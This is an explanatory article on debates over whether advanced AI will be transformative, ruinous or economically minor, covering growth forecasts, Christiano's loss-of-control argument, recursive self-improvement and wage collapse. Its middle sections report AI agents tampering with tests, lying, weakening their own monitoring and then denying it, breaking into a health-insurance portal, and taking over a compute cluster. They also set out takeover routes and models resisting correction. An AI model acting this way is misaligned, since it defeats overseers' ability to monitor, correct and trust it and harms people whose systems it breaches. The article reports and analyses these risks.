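# Claims that advanced AI could be ruinous because it is transformative, and claims that it is economically insignificant

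## Two separate questions: how much AI will change, and whether the change will be bad

Some researchers warn that artificial intelligence (AI) will become so capable that people could lose control of it or lose their livelihoods to it. Other critics think it is overhyped and will barely affect the economy. Both groups distrust the companies that build AI, but they disagree about almost everything else, including what governments should do.

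The dispute over these claims mixes the question of how much AI will change with the question of whether the change will be good or bad for people. Answering one does not settle the other. *Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on the economy and society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, or larger. *Ruinous* means causing mass death, permanent loss of human control, or lasting loss of livelihood and political power for most people. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does harm, but it is not ruinous in this sense. The *economic-insignificance view* holds that AI's effect on output, productivity and work will be small, whatever other harm it does.

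### What counts as large

Economists usually measure the size of an economy by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. GDP growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate become large differences in size over time. An economy growing at a rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or very roughly 70 divided by the percentage. At 2% a year, about the current pace in rich countries, doubling takes 35 years. At 10% it takes about 7, and at 30% under 3.

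In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich requires growth of 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today. Moll and Imas cite forecasts of 10–15% a year from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and of 30% or more from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, and would call even that massive.

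Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, forecasts far less growth than any of them. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his estimate that firms will profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1% or 1.5%. Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’* specifies that this is the total gain over a decade, not a yearly rate. An economy of size 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches 122 after ten years. Acemoglu's upper figure would raise that to 124, while growth of 10% a year would bring the economy to 259 and growth of 30% a year to nearly 1,400.

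Acemoglu also states his estimate as a gain of about 0.55% in *total factor productivity* (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, the usual measure of technological progress. A bakery raises its TFP when it gets more bread from the same bakers and ovens, whereas buying a second oven may only raise its output per baker. TFP forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula with different assumptions and reached a very different answer.

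A growth rate leaves out when the gains arrive and who gets them, so two more terms are needed. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into products, firms and daily use after its invention, and it can be slow. In Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson says that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefits. The *labour share* is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. Suppose an economy doubles from 100 to 200 while the labour share drops from 60% to 20%. Workers' total income then falls from 60 to 40. So a very large effect can also be very bad, even if the machines do exactly what their owners want.

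### Four combinations

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak separate how much AI changes the world from whether the change is good. They describe five possible futures without assigning them probabilities. In two of these, "Futurama" and "AI-Dystopia", AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial or computer revolutions. The technical assumptions are nearly the same, but AI reduces poverty in Futurama, while in AI-Dystopia it brings mass surveillance and enriches a tiny elite. Two other futures, "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse", assume AI that improves itself without human help. The first ends in abundance and the second in extinction. Aaronson and Barak add that people living in the same future might disagree about whether it is Futurama or AI-Dystopia.

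Their fifth world, "AI-Fizzle", has no separate good and bad versions. In it, AI progress stalls, its impact is limited for both good and bad, and regulation hardly matters. But a technology can add little to output and still do a good deal of damage. Splitting the small-impact case, as well as the large-impact one, into good and bad gives four positions, each of which has defenders.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thinks AI's effect will be large and ruinous. Aaronson and Barak mention him as an advocate of shutting down AI development worldwide. In a comment under their essay, he argued that disaster does not require a machine with one strange goal, such as making paperclips. He wrote that a machine with thousands of desires would be just as deadly if satisfying some of them used up everything within reach and none of them involved people living happily.

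On size, Yudkowsky has no quarrel with the enthusiasts. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose position is large and good, wrote in 2023 that AI is "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone". *AI as Social Technology* quotes the phrase as typical of a genre in which AI dissolves the faults of human institutions and leaves only progress. Andrew McAfee makes a soberer version of the case in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, where he predicts a big wave of productivity growth without massive, lasting unemployment. (He also co-founded a company that helps firms adopt AI.)

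Acemoglu is the best-known proponent of the view that AI's effects will be small and harmful, and he thinks they will be harmful partly because they are small. According to Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), he most fears "so-so automation", for which the self-checkout kiosk is the standard example. A shop installs kiosks and employs fewer cashiers. The kiosks are barely better than the cashiers were, so the shop saves some wages but the economy produces hardly anything extra. A much more powerful technology would have created new wealth that could be used to compensate the cashiers or hire them elsewhere, but the kiosks create almost none.

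The remaining position is that AI's effects will be small and harmless, and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University comes closest to holding it. "It's not going to be a revolution," he told Marketplace, and he ranked recent inventions such as smartphones well below the change from horses to trucks. He has bet Brynjolfsson $400 that US productivity growth will average no more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. He doesn't expect mass unemployment either. PCMag's *AI and Employment* summarises an earlier talk in which he observed that the United States had more bank tellers than when cash machines arrived, and that the spreadsheet had eliminated a million bookkeeping and clerical jobs while the number of financial analysts rose by 1.5 million. The fall in the labour share, he said, had "nothing to do with AI". These arguments are all about work, so someone could accept them and still worry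 about other harms, such as forged videos.

Some people's views don't fit neatly into these boxes. In a debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026), Acemoglu grants that current models have impressive capabilities and that AI is potentially very important and transformative. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor fit even less well. Their *normal technology view* is that AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet, and will spread over decades under human control. Prospect reports Narayanan's comparison as a claim that AI will be just as transformative as those two technologies. That would be a large change by everyday standards, but far smaller than what Yudkowsky or Andreessen has in mind.

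### How the two criticisms came to be confused

In December 2024, after attending an AI conference in Berkeley, the technology journalist Casey Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published in Platformer. He wrote that outsiders believe AI "is fake and sucks", while people who build or study the technology believe it is "real and dangerous". Newton sided with the second camp.

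In Newton's account, the outsiders argue that large language models, the systems behind products like ChatGPT, predict text and do not understand concepts as people do, and that making them bigger has begun to bring diminishing returns. They believe these limits are inherent in the approach, so the products will never be good enough to repay what they cost. They conclude that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever. Newton associated this view with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University.

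Every step in that chain concerns what AI can do or earn, not whether it is dangerous. Newton's labels nevertheless pair "real" with "dangerous", which excludes the view that AI is both overrated and dangerous. He undercuts this pairing at the end by conceding that both camps think AI could go very badly.

Within a day, Marcus replied in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* that the division is a false dichotomy, because an unintelligent system can still be dangerous. A model with no grasp of facts works well for producing propaganda, and one that makes things up is dangerous when an army uses it to choose targets.

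In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, the media scholar David Karpf describes a case in which overselling a technology itself caused harm. ShotSpotter is a system of sensors that is supposed to tell police where someone has fired a gun. In Karpf's account, it did not work well enough to rely on, and this was a more immediate problem than the surveillance that worried early critics, who assumed it worked. Police departments spent millions on it, wasted officers' time and harassed innocent people. The failure hurt the public, and not just investors, because governments believed the sales pitch. Karpf grants that generative AI works better than ShotSpotter, but its makers also promise far more.

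The most detailed answer came from Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education. His *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* lists nine groups of sceptics, though the ninth is Marcus alone, who fits several of the others. The groups include cognitive scientists who doubt that bigger language models will lead to general intelligence, novelists, schoolteachers, and programmers who enjoy finding the models' odd failures. Riley also names fields he has left out, including economics, medicine and the military. He asks whether each group thinks AI is fake or sucks, and his answer is nearly always no. Only the "neo-Luddite wing", mostly journalists hostile to Silicon Valley's business model, gets a "kind of". Riley is a sceptic himself and a friend of Marcus, and he offers the list as his own impression. Still, the groups differ too much for a single label to cover them. The scholars around Timnit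 Gebru's research institute DAIR regard AI as a powerful tool in the wrong hands, while the "Princeton School" of Narayanan and Kapoor rather likes AI and wants less talk of doom.

The mix-up also happens in reverse. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, puts predictions that AI will make humans extinct and predictions that it will cure cancer under the same heading of hype. As a judgement about size this is coherent, since both predictions assume enormous capability. It does hide the fact that the people who make them want opposite things. (Some sceptics go further and treat the warnings as a form of advertising.)

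### Dates and conditions

Much of the disagreement between Newton and Marcus shrinks once it is clear what period each claim covers. Marcus said that the language models of 2024 were overrated and that progress was slowing. He also said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work, will come, "just not soon". He wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns, but not the entire species. He thought even a 5% chance that he was wrong was reason enough to prepare at once, because a global treaty tends to take a decade. In his second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus calls concern about superintelligence legitimate and disputes only that superintelligence is near. His bet on a slowdown has held up poorly, but his argument for preparing never depended on it.

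Acemoglu also distinguishes between present and future AI. When CBS asked him whether some human activities would stay beyond machines, he answered "today, absolutely", and added that he did not know what AI would be capable of in 15 years, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*.

It also matters whether a claim is a forecast or a conditional. A forecast is a claim that something *will* happen, and a good one includes a date. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes the essayist Freddie deBoer's offer to bet that the economy will stay basically "normal" through February 2029, as measured by unemployment, GDP, wages and inequality. Moll and Imas have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, and they decline to argue about 2080 or 2100.

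A person can say what would follow if something happened while doubting that it will happen. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require something like AGI, which he doubts is near. He also said that if 30% or 40% of new graduates could not find work, he would expect revolutions, judging by history. Neither remark contradicts his estimate of 1.5%. His warning on CBS that US unemployment could triple within a decade is harder to reconcile with that estimate. He was describing a worst case in which governments and businesses do nothing, but it seems to require automation of well over 5% of tasks.

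Evidence that bears on a forecast may have little bearing on a conditional claim. If the economy is still normal in 2029, deBoer's forecast will have been right, but that won't refute the claim that a self-improving AI would kill everyone if someone built one. It also won't show that AI has fizzled as LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle* defines the term, because that definition requires that transformative AI *never* arrives.

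A person can therefore say both of the following and be consistent:

> AI will add no more than 1.5% to GDP over the next ten years. If people later build machines that are smarter than they are and that they cannot correct, those machines could permanently end human control.

The two sentences conflict only if the machines arrive within those ten years and would have to change the economy before they could do their damage.

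As of December 2026, AI is very capable, but its measured effect on the whole economy is small. Moll and Imas think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, and point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. US productivity growth has picked up, but in Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and Productivity*, the economist Chad Syverson notes that the rise began while investment in AI was still small. He doubts that AI started it alone, though AI may be contributing by now.

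## The case that people could lose control of AI more capable than they are

*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The argument that this could happen has four premises. AI comes to exceed people at most valuable work. People let it act without supervision, or it finds a way to do so. Training does not reliably give it the goals its developers intended. Once it is strong enough, attempts to correct it fail. (A goal, in this argument, is just the result that a system's actions tend to bring about. The system need not be conscious or bear anyone ill will.)

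Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, made a detailed recent version of this case in three public lectures in November 2026. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the lectures. Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and later ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself.

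### Why each step needs a very capable system

The argument is about *strong AGI*, AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. A chess program that beats every grandmaster threatens nobody because people keep the advantage in everything except chess, but they would have no such advantage over strong AGI. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports Christiano's view that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

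People would also stop supervising AI because it is competent. If an assistant makes a mistake in every second email, its employer reads each one before it goes out, which also keeps the employer in control. Once the assistant writes better emails than the employer does, the employer soon lets it send them unchecked. Competition also discourages supervision, because a company or government that insists on checking everything will be slower than a rival that doesn't. Eventually people may be unable to check AI's work even if they want to. According to BetaKit, Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI.

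The premise about training mostly concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader may be a person, a program or another model, and it can only reward work that looks successful to it. For example, if the task is to repair software and the score depends on whether the software passes a set of tests, a model can get full marks by making the repair or by tampering with the tests. If developers notice the tampering and penalise it, training then favours whatever still scores well, including honest repairs and any tampering they missed. Christiano argues that current methods already produce models that cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

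A weak model can't find a clever way to cheat, or can't hide it, so its developers see the fault and have a chance to fix it. Stronger models are harder to examine. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that assesses AI risks, describes one reason in its *Notes*. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 tests of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. This makes a good result less reassuring, although a model that recognises a test won't necessarily misbehave outside it.

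The last premise explains how a fault in AI could become a catastrophe, when people deal with most faulty technology by switching it off. Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks AI could take over through hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Almost any goal would give such a system a reason to resist correction, because it couldn't reach the goal if people switched it off or retrained it.

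Every step of the argument depends on AI being highly capable. The makers of a weak system with bad goals would have given it little responsibility, and they could withdraw it. Such a system can still do harm, as Marcus says of armies that trust unreliable software to choose targets, but the people who choose to use it can change their minds. So anyone who shows that AI will remain mediocre has answered the argument. Showing that firms will adopt AI slowly isn't enough, because the premises concern what the systems can do, not how many firms buy them.

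Because the premises share this dependence, multiplying their probabilities can understate the chance that all four hold. Giving each premise an 80% chance yields 41%, but only if the premises are independent. If AI becomes extremely capable, people are more likely to hand it responsibility and less likely to catch its faults or be able to stop it.

### How AI could speed up its own development

*Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how this would speed up AI progress. A company hands much of its coding and experimentation to its model, so the next model arrives sooner. That model does even more of the work, so its successor arrives sooner still. Each round leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts helping to build the next one.

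The loop speeds up only if AI's boost to research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research *s* times as fast, while the next improvement takes *d* times as much work as the last one because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Each generation then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, *s* is 1.5 and *d* is 1.2, the next ones take 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. By the third generation, there is no longer time for an eight-month safety check. Mathematically, an endless series of generations would fit into 12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months, though some physical limit would end it earlier. If the values of *s* and *d* are swapped, the next generations take 15 months and then almost 19, so progress slows even though AI is still helping with the research.

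Christiano thinks the explosive case is a real possibility. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano, in a statement on joining the OpenAI board in September 2026, called the evidence uncertain but said that fully automated AI research could overcome both diminishing returns and limits on computing power. It might then, he said, produce more algorithmic progress within six months than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago.

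### What METR measured at Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little information beyond what the companies chose to publish about themselves. Then Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its findings at length in his blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

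METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in training, and internal staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. Their main measure was an index that combines many standard tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

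The cause is harder to establish than the speed-up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, though it considers this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Such an improvement can speed up progress without any AI doing research.

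Anthropic's employees believe the effect on their own work is much larger: in informal polls, those using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole might be only about twice as productive. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job takes 1/2 + 1/24 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The unchanged half is a *bottleneck*, a task that limits total output because AI does not speed it up.

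Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the typical engineer produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from the company's code figures that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. He assumed that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

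METR's headline figure could also be too high or too low. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" ones. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But METR may be underestimating what happens once AI takes over more of the research. It found that AI mainly assists human researchers for now, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

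Outsiders can't settle these questions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a report of rapid progress might please investors. However, METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also reached a conclusion awkward for Anthropic, that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

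The doubling is decent evidence that the loop is in its early stages at one company, but weaker evidence that AI will soon be able to overpower governments, because tasks like persuading people or running a long campaign against resistance are among the messiest.

### Forecasts that moved later, then much earlier

The best-known scenario built on recursive self-improvement is "AI 2027", published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. Manuel's *AI 2027* quotes the scenario's opening prediction that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. In the scenario, AI automates programming and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within months, all during 2027. In one of its endings, the AI kills everyone. The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for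 this process to start, but its forecasts already allowed for later dates.

By the end of 2025 the group had moved its dates back and expected AI to code autonomously in the 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034, according to the Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with events and found that the quantities they could measure were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

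AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier.

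After METR's report changed their minds, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. Previously, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given even odds of it arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

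From METR's figures, they calculate that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the timeline in "AI 2027". In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by November. They admit that the model was wrong and say they have no firm explanation yet, so they also tried simpler methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027, and extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028. Their own model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match METR's estimate. These dates are fairly close together, but most of the methods rely on information from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

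Mowshowitz is not optimistic about AI, but he thinks the forecasters overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He advises people to prepare both for a wild 2027 and for a 2029 in which things look mostly normal.

### Whether bottlenecks would stop the loop

Faster coding need not lead to superintelligence if something else holds research back. Experiments use scarce computer chips whether people or AI design them, and some knowledge can only be gained slowly, from real-world experience. If AI can't speed up a tenth of the work, research can never become more than ten times as fast, even if the rest takes no time. Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the International AI Safety Report, makes a broader version of this objection. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports his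 comments on the delayed forecast of late 2025. He called AI's performance uneven and said that a scenario like "AI 2027" would require far more practical skill in a complicated world. He also said that the world's enormous inertia will delay any complete change in society.

METR found no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view changed several times as more information came in, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of the subject. Christiano compares AI research with mathematics, where he reckons AI produced more advances in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade. He concedes that AI research is messier and needs more computing power, but it also attracts far more money and attention. The comparison is limited because a mathematician can check a proof without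 running an experiment, while an idea for a better model usually has to be tested in a training run.

Murray's point about inertia applies more to society than to laboratories, since a company can automate its own research while hospitals and law firms carry on as before. Even if a bottleneck limited the speed-up to tenfold, a decade of research would take only a year. The objection is a good reason to doubt that the loop would run without limit, but its defenders would have to show that the loop would stop before AI became dangerous, which is much harder.

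### What misbehaving agents have shown

Fast progress would be far less worrying if training reliably produced the intended goals. The clearest evidence comes from *agents*, AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. In the episode Christiano considers most important, agents that OpenAI was testing went beyond their assignment and took over the computer cluster running the test. The incident also involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thinks it unfolded almost as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

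By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* In one case, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, an agent broke into a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system. The government learned of it only months later, and the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* reports that in two more cases agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring systems, and one of the agents then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

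The nineteen cases establish that agents sometimes get around controls that their developers meant to be effective, but they can't show how often agents misbehave. Companies run huge numbers of agents and publish only the cases they find.

A sceptic can reply that all this is evidence about bad training, not about growing power. The reply has some merit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists problems that Anthropic disclosed in August, and some of them look like ordinary carelessness, which a more careful company could avoid. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had let agents with access to sensitive resources run without monitoring or restrictions.

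But bad training is the third premise of the argument, so the sceptic has conceded part of it. Capability then determines how much damage the fault can do. A chatbot from 2023 with the same tendency to ignore limits could not have broken into anything, so it would have produced a bad answer. The sceptic could still defend the position with evidence that developers can repair these faults faster than the models gain power. Christiano calls the available fixes promising but partial, and thinks developers may need to slow down or stop.

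In its August risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. In its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR is right, the main protection in mid-2026 was the models' limited ability, the only protection that further progress is certain to weaken.

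### How likely Christiano thinks a takeover is

In his first lecture Christiano said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he does not expect them to take the fastest route. Even with realistic policy responses, he considers the risk "exceptionally high", though he does not give a number for it. He sees meaningful risk within six to 12 months, but thinks much of the total risk lies later. He also said that there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events to calculate these risks from, so every figure is someone's subjective opinion.

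The coin flip is easy to confuse with a second estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. This is an estimate of what AI will be able to do, and a takeover would also require AI to try and succeed.

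Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) quotes earlier estimates from Christiano: a 10–20% chance of a takeover in which many or most people die, and up to a 50-50 chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level. His 2026 definition of takeover does not require mass death, although he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. The two sets of figures therefore don't show that he has become more pessimistic about how human-level AI would turn out, but he now expects it to arrive much sooner.

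## The case that obedient AI could still ruin most people by replacing their labour

Suppose developers solve the problem that worries Christiano, and AI always does what its owner tells it to. Even if nobody planned it, most people could still lose their livelihoods and political power, because both depend on other people needing them. Firms need workers, so workers can bargain or strike. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and millions of people who obey most laws voluntarily. If AI can do the work, generate the tax revenue and staff the army, powerful people have much less reason to offer everyone else anything.

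### Wages when machines can do the same work

If a company pays people $30 an hour to process insurance claims, and a machine can do what a person does in an hour for $5, a worker who asks for $30 will lose the job. So will one who asks for $10. The wage for this work can't stay much above $5 unless customers will pay extra to deal with a person.

Now suppose the company keeps all 100 people at $5 and spends the $2,500 it saves on machine time. If there are enough claims, it can process 600 for the same $3,000. Output rises sixfold, while the workers' share of the spending falls from all of it to a sixth. That share keeps falling as the company adds machines, and if machine time gets cheaper, the wage falls too.

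In the past, workers replaced by machines could usually move to jobs that machines couldn't do. Cheap machine output often made those jobs more valuable. For example, an insurer that can process claims for almost nothing may want more salespeople. So the argument depends on what happens when AI can do nearly everything.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation and investment affect wages. It divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine needs to do them. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks. Producing anything takes a mix of tasks, so when investors build plenty of machines for the easy ones, people's work on the rest becomes more valuable, which raises wages. But displaced workers compete for the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. If automation outpaces investment, the second effect is larger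 and wages fall.

In their simulations, what happens to wages depends on the speed of automation. When machines take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by roughly 2% a year and wages rise with it, much as they have for a century. When machines can do every task within 20 years, growth eventually reaches 18% a year, but wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. With full automation in five years, wages collapse after about three. In a fourth scenario, AI takes over many tasks at once but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse in this case too, but start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

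With the model's starting values, a wage "collapse" is a fall to a little over a third of the initial wage. If the stock of machines and other capital never grew, wages would hit that floor when machines could do about 82% of tasks, up from 61% at the start. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and aren't forecasts, but they show that wages can collapse while there are still many tasks only people can do.

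Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways, with opposite effects on wages. In the first, production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and wages eventually collapse even if some tasks always remain for people. In the second, AI also automates research, and technology improves so fast that wages rise along with everything else. They expect both effects to occur but don't model them together, so they leave open whether workers would end up richer or poorer than they are now.

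The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo thinks workers as a group would end up no poorer, even though their share of income would shrink to almost nothing. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all useful work if it has enough *compute*, or computing power, and that compute keeps growing. In the simplest version of his model, total output is

> *Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *C*)

where *Q* is the economy's compute, *C* is the compute it would take to replicate everything human workers do, and *A* is the output that one unit of compute yields. Workers together earn *A* × *C*, the cost of replacing them, so their share of income is *C* / (*Q* + *C*). If *Q* is nine times as large as *C*, workers get 10% of all income. If it grows to 99 times as large, they get 1%, although their pay hasn't changed.

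Restrepo argues that total wages wouldn't fall below their level before AI because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If AI makes nearly everything cheap, the insurance worker's $5 may also buy more than $30 used to. But the proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers also need capital, and the model's starting values imply that renting it becomes about three times as expensive under full automation, including for people in the AI-free zone. Restrepo answers that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined total of wages and income from land would still rise, though this is less reassuring for tenants, who don't receive the income from land.

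He puts the world's present computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the world's computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. These figures suggest that the labour share could collapse soon only if AI did people's work with far less computation than a brain uses, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic, or if computing capacity grew enormously.

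Partial automation looks much less alarming. The most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32% higher by 2030. Pay in office and other mental work grows more slowly than it would without AI, but pay elsewhere grows faster. Some people would be much worse off in such an economy, but there would still be demand for most people's work.

### How lost wages could become lost power

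Low wages alone need not be ruinous if people can vote themselves a share of what AI produces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that people might lose this ability too. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or boycotting. The other reason is that these institutions have always needed people to keep them running, which limits how badly they can fail those people.

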